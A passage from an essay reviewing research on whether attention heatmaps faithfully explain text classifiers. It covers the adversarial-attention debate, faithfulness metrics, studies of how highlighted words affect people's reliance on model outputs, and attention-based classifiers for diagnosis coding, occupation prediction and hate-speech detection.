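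Jain and Wallace's claim that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction is also doubtful for a recurrent encoder. The vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so the two heatmaps may highlight the same evidence in different places. In that case the heatmaps wouldn't contradict each other, but a highlighted word might not be where the evidence came from.

### Equal weights and different random seeds

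Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on recurrent classifiers. They first trained classifiers with equal weights on every position to check whether each task needs attention. On AG News, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. The difference was also small for hockey and baseball posts (0.934 against 0.942) and for film-review sentences (0.822 against 0.831). It was larger for IMDB reviews (0.879 against 0.902), anemia (0.899 against 0.938) and especially diabetes (0.706 against 0.775).

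They concluded that the two news tasks can't help settle the dispute, because there is no point in explaining a classifier by a component it doesn't need. They dropped both tasks and kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case. This is reasonable for researchers choosing test cases, but developers can still show heatmaps for an AG News classifier, and users can't know that equal weights would have done almost as well. However, a classifier trained with learned weights may rely on them even if the task doesn't require it, as Vashishth and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests.

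The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting values for training. The weights stayed similar for film-review sentences but varied widely for summaries without the diabetes code. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less remarkable.

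The same variation is a problem for a hospital that retrains its classifier on the same data with a new seed, because the heatmap for a given summary may change even when the prediction does not. The two classifiers may really work differently, so the change doesn't prove that either heatmap is unfaithful. But a clinician who takes the heatmap to show the medical reason for a prediction would get two different reasons for the same prediction.

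### Adversaries trained on a whole dataset

To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. Each had to imitate the predictions of a normally trained model while using different attention weights. For each document, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the normal model. The first term keeps the predictions close and the second pushes the weights apart, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The adversary has much less freedom than Jain and Wallace's search, because a single set of learned numbers must produce the weights for every document.

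The adversaries still succeeded to a considerable extent. Wiegreffe and Pinter report one for each of four tasks with an average divergence of at least 0.4:

| Task | F1, normal model | F1, adversary | Average change in output (TVD) | Divergence of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
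| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Moving 58% to 74% of the attention to other words would produce divergences this large. Increasing the divergence further lowered the F1 score in some tasks. For diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of only 0.690. For IMDB, the score was still 0.888 at a divergence of 0.691, which is almost complete separation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the results lend support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's version considerably exaggerates it. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the per-document search moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary spread substantial weight over several words. As in the earlier tests, summaries with the diabetes code were the hardest to manipulate.

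### Reusing the weights in a simpler model

The remaining experiment tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a word-level model, which processes each word without seeing its neighbors, and gave it a fixed set of weights for each document. They argued that if the adversarial weights were as good an explanation as the original weights, the word-level model should perform equally well with either set. The table shows the F1 scores.

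| Weights given to the word-level model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the normal recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In all four tasks, the word-level model performed better with the normal model's weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anemia. To explain the exception, Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the skewed data and to an adversary that stayed closer to the normal model.

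The diabetes comparison is less fair than the IMDB one because the diabetes adversary was already a poor imitation of the normal model. All the adversaries in this test used the same $\lambda$ of 0.001, which produced the adversary with an F1 score of 0.690 on diabetes and one that scored 0.905 on IMDB.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take the results as evidence that the normal weights capture a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. The weights capture how useful each word is for the task. The highlighted words help another model find the right category, so they should also help a coder find the right line. But the test doesn't show how important those words are to the recurrent classifier, because it removes that classifier's encoder before measuring.

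The IMDB result also supports Jain and Wallace in one respect. The adversary was as accurate as a normal classifier, yet its weights were worse guides than equal weights. It must have attended mostly to words that are little use by themselves, presumably because its encoder had moved the relevant information into their vectors. A recurrent classifier can therefore be very accurate while its heatmap highlights nearly uninformative words.

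### What the two teams established

The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing and confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks. They say this should give pause to anyone who hopes attention will provide a single faithful account of how a model connects inputs to outputs. They also see value in testing alternative weights, provided that a trained model can produce them.

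Jain and Wallace showed that many predictions would stay much the same even if the attention weights changed drastically. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that such changes are harder to achieve in a complete model, but often still possible. Neither result shows whether the original weights are faithful, meaning that they correctly indicate what drove the original model. An adversary is a different model with a different encoder, so each model's weights could be faithful to that model's own calculation.

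Neither team asked people to judge whether the heatmaps were plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other explanations exist, but people must evaluate it. That defends earlier work that used attention to produce convincing highlights, but it doesn't help an auditor. An auditor should worry more about the trained adversaries than about weights chosen separately for each document, because a company could only deploy the former.

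In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own tasks. This is good advice for a hospital too. However, passing the tests would show only that its classifier's weights are necessary, stable and hard to replace.

### A score for how hard the weights are to replace

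The adversarial test requires training many models with different values of $\lambda$. In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) simplified the test by using the Jensen-Shannon divergence in training as well. Unlike the KL term, this divergence has an upper limit, so they could put both terms on a scale from 0 to 1, give them equal weight and train a single adversary. Their score, AtteFa, is the scaled change in predictions divided by the scaled change in attention weights, with a maximum of 1. The score is low when the adversary changes the weights a lot and the predictions very little.

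The first test used artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words. In one set, each review contained a single positive or negative word, and all the other words were "something". The average score was 0.82 with a word-level encoder and 0.03 with a recurrent encoder. The recurrent adversary still classified the reviews with an F1 score of 0.947, although its attention barely overlapped with the normal model's. Since only one word in each review was informative, the encoder must have carried that word's information to other positions.

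With word-level encoders, scores generally fell as Amini and Kosseim added informative words, and came close to zero when at least three-quarters of the words were informative. This fits the diabetes exception and their explanation that attention can shift freely among words that all support the same category.

On six real datasets, scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 with recurrent encoders and from 0.19 to 0.44 with word-level ones. Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is not very faithful even with word-level encoders. But their scale makes those scores look worse than they are. An adversary that always gives a probability of 0.5 makes worthless predictions on a balanced dataset. If its weights are completely different and the normal model is confident and correct, the score is still only 0.5, because each prediction is halfway from the normal model's to the opposite extreme. The word-level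 adversary for IMDB scored 0.38 with an F1 of 0.16, so it had failed to find a usable alternative to the original weights.

AtteFa also measures how easily a different model could use different weights, so a low score can't prove that the original weights are unfaithful. Amini and Kosseim limited the metric to two-category tasks and a single attention layer. It would not transfer directly to transformers, where an adversary could swap two heads and change the weights in each without changing the model's calculation.

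### Weights that track information in the vectors

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked whether the encoder vectors with the largest attention weights contain the most information about the output. They collected the vector with the largest weight in each document, then the one with the second largest, and so on. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the vectors and the output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

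For recurrent encoders with the form of attention that Yang and colleagues used, the weighted Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which counts disagreements near the top more heavily, averaged 0.92. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, tau fell in all 11 datasets. When they fixed the vectors and trained the attention component from scratch, tau stayed about the same or rose slightly. Attention therefore learns to find informative vectors. A simpler form of attention, which scores vectors by a dot product, did much worse, averaging 0.45 across all encoders.

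Wen and colleagues then trained adversarial models using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On seven classification tasks, tau fell by no more than 0.09, although the weights had changed considerably. They consider this encouraging because even an adversarial model's weights track informative vectors. This also helps explain how two models can make the same predictions with different heatmaps, since each encoder may put the information in different positions and its attention component may then weight those positions heavily.

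The result is encouraging about the vectors, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the input words, which are what users are shown. The analysis also compares averages over a whole dataset, so it does not show that the top vector in a particular summary was the most informative. They found the ranking unreliable when the weights were close together, which agrees with Serrano and Smith's removal tests.

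### The dispute since 2022

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the work that followed the first two papers. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on several tasks with recurrent models and again found that the outputs changed little. One reason, according to Tutek and Šnajder, is that all positions in such models influence the prediction roughly equally. Ju and colleagues agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter on method, arguing that a model with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

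Grimsley and colleagues went further, arguing that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between attention and the output from the rest of the network. This argument would undermine both the usual reading of a heatmap and the experiments against that reading. The claim seems too strong, because replacing the weights and recording the output is a well-defined experiment. It is still unclear how much we can learn from that experiment about how the model normally works.

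Bibal and colleagues found no agreed way to evaluate faithfulness, partly because researchers tested different tasks and models. They report that Jacovi and Goldberg concluded the two original teams started from different assumptions. Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of the same decision, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the first objection into a formal requirement. Under its definition, an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a chosen set of interventions within some tolerance, and only if training prepared the model for those interventions. Shuffled attention weights would fail the second condition in an ordinary classifier. Deleting words would also fail, unless the model had trained on texts with missing words. This requirement keeps researchers from drawing conclusions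 from a model's erratic behavior in unfamiliar conditions, but a hospital could apply it only to a classifier whose developer had planned for the test.

Other recent work still treats the substitution results as a serious problem for attention. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) repeats Jain and Wallace's demand that a faithful explanation be exclusive, and considers raw attention an unreliable causal explanation of decisions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the results as a reason to change the heads' behavior directly instead of only looking at attention patterns. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter, whom it describes as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis to test against the model.

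All three discuss transformers, but Jain and Wallace's evidence came mainly from recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Dangal and Shakya make a similar point about the original studies and present their own experiment as an extension to language models. In their experiment, each layer still calculated its own attention from the raised scores, which partly answers the complaint about detached weights. But the models had not been trained with such scores, so the experiment would probably fail the new requirement too.

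## Studies of people shown highlighted words

A hospital could still display heatmaps it knows are often unfaithful if they helped coders make better decisions. Tests on the classifier alone can't show whether they do, so researchers have asked people to judge texts with a model's help, sometimes with highlighted words and sometimes without. In several of these experiments, highlights made people more willing to accept the model's output but did little to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

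### How researchers measure reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decisions, although accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgment.

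Suppose a model chooses between two categories and is right with probability $p$. If people accept a share $A_r$ of its right outputs and a share $A_w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{joint accuracy} = p\,A_r + (1-p)(1-A_w).$$

Suppose a new display raises the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs they accept by the same amount $\delta$. If the model is right with probability $p$, joint accuracy changes by $\delta(2p-1)$. With a model that is right 87% of the time, a 10-point increase in both shares raises joint accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, even though people have become no better at spotting errors. A study therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

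Even separate figures can mislead, because a person who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake alone. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking for a decision before and after showing the model's output. They then calculate two shares:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was at first wrong and the model was right.
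- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was at first right and the model was wrong.

Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which did not involve a text task, participants welcomed explanations and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations did not change how many recommendations they accepted.

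### Deceptive hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. In each condition, 80 workers judged 20 reviews each. The classifier, a linear model that gave every word a fixed coefficient, was 87% accurate. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest coefficients. It did not show which category a word supported, but it was otherwise much closer to the model's calculation than a typical attention heatmap.

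Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. The model's prediction raised this to 61.9%, and adding the heatmap raised it to 72.5%. Telling workers about the model's accuracy instead of showing the heatmap had a similar effect (74.6%).

The gain from the heatmap came almost entirely from workers accepting more predictions. Workers who saw the heatmap followed 78.7% of the predictions. This rate and their accuracy imply that they accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted the same share of predictions at random would have been right 71.2% of the time.

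Lai and Tan also shaded randomly chosen words. Workers then followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. The real heatmap had a larger effect than the random one, so the workers responded to which words were shaded. But shading unrelated to the model also increased their trust, much as a polished interface does in Jacovi and Miller's example.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and exam questions

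In Lai and Tan's experiment, people would have done best by accepting every prediction the model made. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the same problem in other studies that credited explanations with improving decisions. They therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as unassisted people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their experiments involved 1,626 crowd workers and three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

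The highlights in the reviews came from LIME or from one of the researchers, who marked a convincing phrase. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments. The baseline in every comparison was the model's prediction and its confidence, which is more demanding than a baseline of no help.

For beer reviews, the model was 84% accurate and unassisted people were 82% accurate. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either alone. When the words supporting the prediction were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy for book reviews or LSAT questions either.

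The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people who saw such explanations did about 5% better than the baseline when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's errors on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

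Some displays may do less harm. In a pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both sentiments in different colors reduced over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens favorably and ends unfavorably. If only the opening is highlighted, a reader can easily stop there. In the main study, they highlighted both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with those predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even so, for beer reviews, 70% found the assistance useful when it included these two-sided highlights chosen by a person, compared with 57% for confidence alone.

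### Trained tutors

Crowd workers may not behave like professionals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise, meaning praise for effort rather than ability. GPT-4 supplied a label, and in some conditions it also highlighted parts of the message, explained its reasoning in writing, or did both. Participants judged 20 messages in each condition, and GPT-4 mislabeled four of them.

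In the table, each cell gives the figure for tutors first and for lay people second. The times exclude outliers.

| Display | Accuracy (%) | Wrong when the model was wrong (%) | Wrong when the model was right (%) | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6 / 71.4 | 51.6 / 53.6 | 25.1 / 22.3 | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 70.3 / 74.2 | 66.0 / 75.5 | 20.6 / 13.4 | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and highlights | 70.7 / 76.2 | 65.4 / 79.2 | 20.2 / 9.9 | 11.1 / 12.6 |
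| Label and reasoning | 72.6 / 74.8 | 75.0 / 79.7 | 15.6 / 11.5 | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| All three | 72.9 / 76.8 | 71.8 / 83.9 | 16.0 / 8.3 | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants took almost twice as long with highlights as with the label alone. Written reasoning significantly increased acceptance of both wrong and right labels. By this measure, highlights were less risky than written reasoning, but they brought no clear benefit. In every condition, participants were less accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time.

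Acceptance of wrong outputs is hard to interpret because people may make the same errors without the model. In the first row, tutors misjudged 51.6% of the difficult messages without seeing the model's label and 66.0% when they saw the label alone, so only about 14 points of their apparent over-reliance came from the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that experts under-rely on AI and novices over-rely on it. The tutors rejected more correct labels than the lay people, but they were no better at the task without AI, and their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the lay group. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people with much greater skill than the public, such as experienced medical coders, would respond to highlights. Each condition also had only four model errors, which is a small number for estimating a person's over-reliance.

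### Checking a language model's answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 university students to decide whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct. Half of the 120 answers were wrong, and the students had two minutes for each question. In one condition, colored highlights linked facts in the answer to facts in the question.

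Students shown highlighted words took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for students without highlights. They recognized more of the correct answers (84.5% compared with 78.8%) but fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% compared with 72.2%). Results varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference on wrong answers probably was not.

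Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because language models are usually right. On their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, people shown highlights would wrongly reject about 51 fewer correct answers and accept about 17 more wrong ones. This may be a good trade for homework but a bad one for diagnosis codes or hiring decisions, where an error can do much more harm than an unnecessary second check.

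Raees and Papangelis's review also reports discouraging results for feature-based explanations, which include highlights. It lists them among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. But the review sorts studies by their findings and does not combine their effect sizes as a meta-analysis would, and the studies' tasks differ greatly. Some other approaches had positive effects, including cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they accept the model's answer.

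### Agreement with human rationales

An easier way to evaluate highlights is to compare them with human rationales, the words that people mark as evidence for the correct answer. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) did this for a classifier that decides whether one sentence implies another. Recurrent encoders processed the two sentences, and the attention weights in each depended on a summary of the other. The researchers used human rationales for pairs in which the first sentence implied the second.

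The attention weights agreed poorly with the human rationales. They were scattered, with much of the weight on articles and punctuation, while people mostly marked nouns, verbs and adjectives. A simple rule that ignored the classifier and scored words by their similarity to words in the other sentence matched the human choices better, with a correlation of 0.52. Similarly, the physician in Mullenbach and colleagues' study rated such a method about as highly as attention.

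This is evidence that the heatmaps were implausible, but it does not show that they were unfaithful. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot use a known flaw in their dataset to explain why. Words about animals and the outdoors are much more common in one category than in the others, so a model can often guess the category from those words alone. If the classifier used this shortcut, a faithful heatmap would highlight words that seem irrelevant to anyone unaware of the flaw. Annotators were also asked not to mark parts that both sentences repeated word for word, so if the classifier relied on such repetition, a faithful heatmap would score badly for highlighting it.

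People choose rationales without looking at the classifier. A physician would mark the same words whether the classifier relied on "pseudoaneurysm" or on the surgeon's name.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found that the two qualities do come apart. They asked four language models to classify short film-review sentences and then list the words that supported the classification. They also used relevance propagation to choose words. To measure agreement with human rationales, they used Cohen's kappa:

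$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two sets of highlights agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be 58% if each set marked 30% of the words at random.

For English sentences, the kappa between human rationales and the models' own lists of words was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for the fourth. The kappa between human rationales and the words chosen by relevance propagation was mostly close to zero. When Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words, the two methods had similar effects on the models' probabilities, and neither did consistently better. If agreement with people measured faithfulness, the models' lists should have done much better in this erasure test.

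The erasure test may not have been very sensitive, because the most influential words, according to relevance propagation, were usually in the task instructions, which the test did not mask. Brandl and Eberle also requested explanations only when the model had classified the text correctly, so their conclusion that these lists are good explanations doesn't extend to wrong predictions, where a convincing list could do the most harm. Basu and Chakraborty's finding that agreement with people hardly correlates with faithfulness is another reason for caution about the lists.

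Human rationales are still the right standard for some purposes. If a hospital wants highlights to help coders find the relevant line of a summary, it should compare them with the lines that experienced coders would choose.

### Highlights as a reading aid

The best argument for highlights is that they help people find evidence quickly and judge it for themselves. The students who checked answers with highlights were about 25% faster, but the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment became slower. This is possibly because the tutors needed only about six seconds to judge each message, so highlights gave them more to look at without saving much reading. Highlights could save much more reading in a long discharge summary.

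Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that professional social media moderators decided 7.4% faster with structured explanations. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them.

*CARE* (2026) provides preliminary evidence from medicine. Three clinicians reviewed summaries written by a language model and looked for important information that the model had left out. In one condition, a program flagged sentences in the source document that might be missing from the summary. The main measure counted an omission as found if either the clinician or the program had marked it, which gave the assisted condition an advantage. But all three clinicians also marked more true omissions themselves when they had the flags. They agreed with only about half of the flags, so they were not just accepting them. However, the clinicians were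 co-authors of the study, and three people are too few to generalize from.

In these uses, an unfaithful highlight can still help, but only if the highlighted text is enough to settle the question and the reader does not treat the model's choice of that text as further evidence.

Both conditions can fail. A highlighted phrase can show that the summary mentions an aneurysm, but a later sentence might rule it out. To be confident that none does, a coder has to read the rest of the summary or know that the highlights rarely miss contrary evidence.

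People may also struggle to separate the model's reasoning from the evidence in the text. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants often took an explanation to describe both the review's features and the features the AI had considered. The study concludes that highlighted words are insufficient on their own but may be useful alongside other explanations.

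Making the underlying evidence easy to reach seems to help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers factual claims, an AI system's verdicts and two source documents for each claim. The workers overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. In an earlier study of question answering that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Coders may check highlighted evidence more often if it appears in the summary than if they have to open another document. However, the crowd workers who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents, so the people who most need to check the evidence may be the least likely to do it.

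### Differences from high-stakes work

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and 7 used simulated AI systems. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 minutes on a set of 50 reviews and could earn small bonuses for accuracy. They also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which coders and recruiters rarely do.

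These differences could increase or decrease reliance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study in which members of the public judged the accuracy of AI-generated information, suggests that motivated professionals might be less willing to accept a language model's explanations. But a professional who uses a system for months, under time pressure and seeing few errors, might stop reading closely. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show whether that happens.

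The four main experiments also used highlights from sources other than attention: the coefficients of a linear model, LIME or a human expert, and language models told to mark text. They provide good evidence of how people respond to highlighted words, but only Lai and Tan, who included a random heatmap, tested what happens when the shading has no connection to the model. None of the experiments compared a faithful attention heatmap with an unfaithful but equally plausible one, so they cannot show whether coders can tell the difference.

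Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task can miss both the ways clinicians use a system successfully and the ways it fails to help patients. They call for studies in realistic clinical settings. For diagnosis coding, such a study might measure whether highlights help coders find a condition that the summary mentions only once, even if the classifier never suggested the code.

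## Attention in clinical, hiring, moderation and legal classifiers

Researchers have built attention classifiers for work in which errors can seriously harm people. They have presented highlights as reasons for a diagnosis code, signs of what an occupation classifier has learned, grounds for labeling a post hateful, and the facts that bring a case under a statute. The clinical and hiring studies did not test whether the highlighted words drove the prediction. The moderation and legal studies tested this but did not compare the highlights with random words, so their results are hard to interpret.

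### Diagnosis codes

Mullenbach and colleagues wrote that a coding system should be able to explain why it predicted each code, and they offered the passages with the largest attention weights as explanations. Their evidence was ratings from a physician who did not know which of four methods had chosen each passage. They did not check whether the classifier needed the passages to make its predictions.

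The examples show why the ratings can't replace such a check. Logistic regression, one of the other methods, adds up a fixed coefficient for each word. For the aneurysm code, it chose the same passage as attention, and the physician marked the passage as informative both times. For systolic heart failure, where attention had picked out the leaking valve, logistic regression chose a passage mentioning "systolic dysfunction", and the physician marked it as highly informative. Yet logistic regression was a much worse classifier, with an F1 score of 0.27 over all codes, compared with 0.54 for the attention model.

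An erasure test would have been easy to run on this classifier. Its convolutional encoder combined ten neighboring words into each vector, and the physician saw 14 words at a time, so a passage was long enough to contain all the words combined in a vector. Deleting the passage would have shown whether the code depended on it. Coders could have used that information, because about 29% of the classifier's eight most confident codes for each summary did not match the human coders' choices.

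In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to explain a variant of the same classifier without using its attention weights. They trained a simpler proxy model to imitate the classifier. The proxy consists of 8,922 linear models, one for each code, and each adds up the coefficients of the words in the summary. They trained it on the classifier's probabilities rather than the codes that human coders had assigned.

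To test faithfulness, Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared the two models' outputs on new summaries and found a correlation of 0.79. When the classifier had assigned one code and not another, the proxy scored the assigned code higher 99.5% of the time. The classifier leaves nearly 8,900 codes unassigned in a typical summary, though, so the proxy still scores about 45 of them above a typical assigned code. With a fixed threshold for assigning codes, the F1 score between the two models was only 0.42, perhaps partly because the proxy's outputs are not true probabilities.

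Even if their outputs matched perfectly, the two models could rely on different words that usually appear together. Wood-Doughty and colleagues sensibly recommend checking that both models agree on a prediction before using the proxy to explain it, but agreement doesn't rule this out.

They also compared how plausible the proxy's passages and the attention passages were. Another classifier, standing in for the physician, rated 65 of the proxy's 99 passages and 48 of the attention passages as informative. One statistical test found the difference significant, but when they allowed for uncertainty in the ratings, the ranges overlapped (39 to 59 for the proxy and 34 to 52 for attention). This is weak evidence that the proxy's passages are more convincing, and it does not show whether the attention passages were faithful.

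### Occupations and gender

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using nearly 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. A recruiter could use a similar classifier to search for candidates, so mistakes that depend on gender could keep people from getting jobs. One classifier was a recurrent network with attention, and the researchers used its attention weights to indicate which words were predictive. They did not test whether the weights were faithful.

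Their main evidence of bias was the gender gap in each occupation, which they could measure without attention weights. This gap is the difference between the shares of women and men in the occupation whom the classifier recognizes correctly. If it recognizes 80% of male surgeons and 65% of female surgeons, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gaps tended to follow existing gender imbalances, so women fared worse in occupations with few women.

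De-Arteaga and colleagues then removed first names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the biographies. Some of the gap remained, because other words also carry information about gender. So even if a hiring classifier puts a low weight on "she" because it really ignores the word, it may still treat women differently because of words that an auditor did not think to check. Measuring the gap would reveal such a difference whatever its source, and it requires only the classifier's outputs and the applicants' gender and occupation.

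The gap is also an average, so it can't show whether a particular applicant would have done better as a man. Swapping the gendered words in her application is a closer test of that, although it would miss indirect signs of gender. Occupation prediction is also easier to audit than hiring, because each biography has a known correct answer. An employer's biased past decisions are a poor substitute for such answers.

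### Training highlights to match human judgment

Moderation researchers have tried to improve highlights by training them directly. HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, contains 20,148 online posts labeled as normal, offensive or hate speech. Annotators also marked the words that justified the label, and Mathew and colleagues trained attention weights to match those words. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues developed a new version of this training for BERT. They claim that it makes the highlights more faithful as well as closer to human judgment.

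Their training adds a penalty on one of BERT's 144 attention heads to the usual classification loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $a_i$ is the head's attention weight on token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked that token and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Because the weights add up to 1, the penalty is smallest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked tokens and gives none to the rest. The penalty does not measure how much each token affects the output.

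The table shows whether this kind of training made the highlights more faithful. Overlap is a score from 0 to 1 that counts a match when the highlighted and marked words overlap by more than half. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, and negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident when given only the highlight.

| Classifier | Overlap with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
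|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary attention | 0.167 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent, trained attention (2021) | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained attention (2021) | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, trained attention (2025) | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The 2021 training increased the recurrent classifier's agreement with people but left comprehensiveness almost unchanged and made sufficiency worse. It improved none of the three scores for BERT. The 2025 training greatly increased agreement and improved sufficiency, but comprehensiveness fell slightly, so only one of the two faithfulness measures supports the claim of greater faithfulness.

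Even that comparison may not be fair. When Eilertsen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, their own BERT classifier had an overlap of 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the table, so the two ordinary versions of BERT probably differ in how the researchers extracted the highlights. Their own classifier without the penalty would be the right baseline, but they report no faithfulness scores for it.

Their fairness results are a more useful clue. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 100, the overlap rose from 0.02 to 0.57, while the classification F1 score hardly changed (0.67 and 0.69). They also measured how well the classifier separated toxic from normal posts among those that mentioned an identity group. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.717 without the penalty and 0.716 at $\alpha = 100$. A related score, which falls when the classifier wrongly flags harmless posts that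 mention such groups, went from 0.717 to 0.719.

The heatmaps had changed almost completely, but by these scores the classifier was no fairer and treated these groups much as before. If a platform showed an auditor the new heatmaps, which shade insults and threats instead of irrelevant words, the auditor might easily conclude that the classifier had become fairer.

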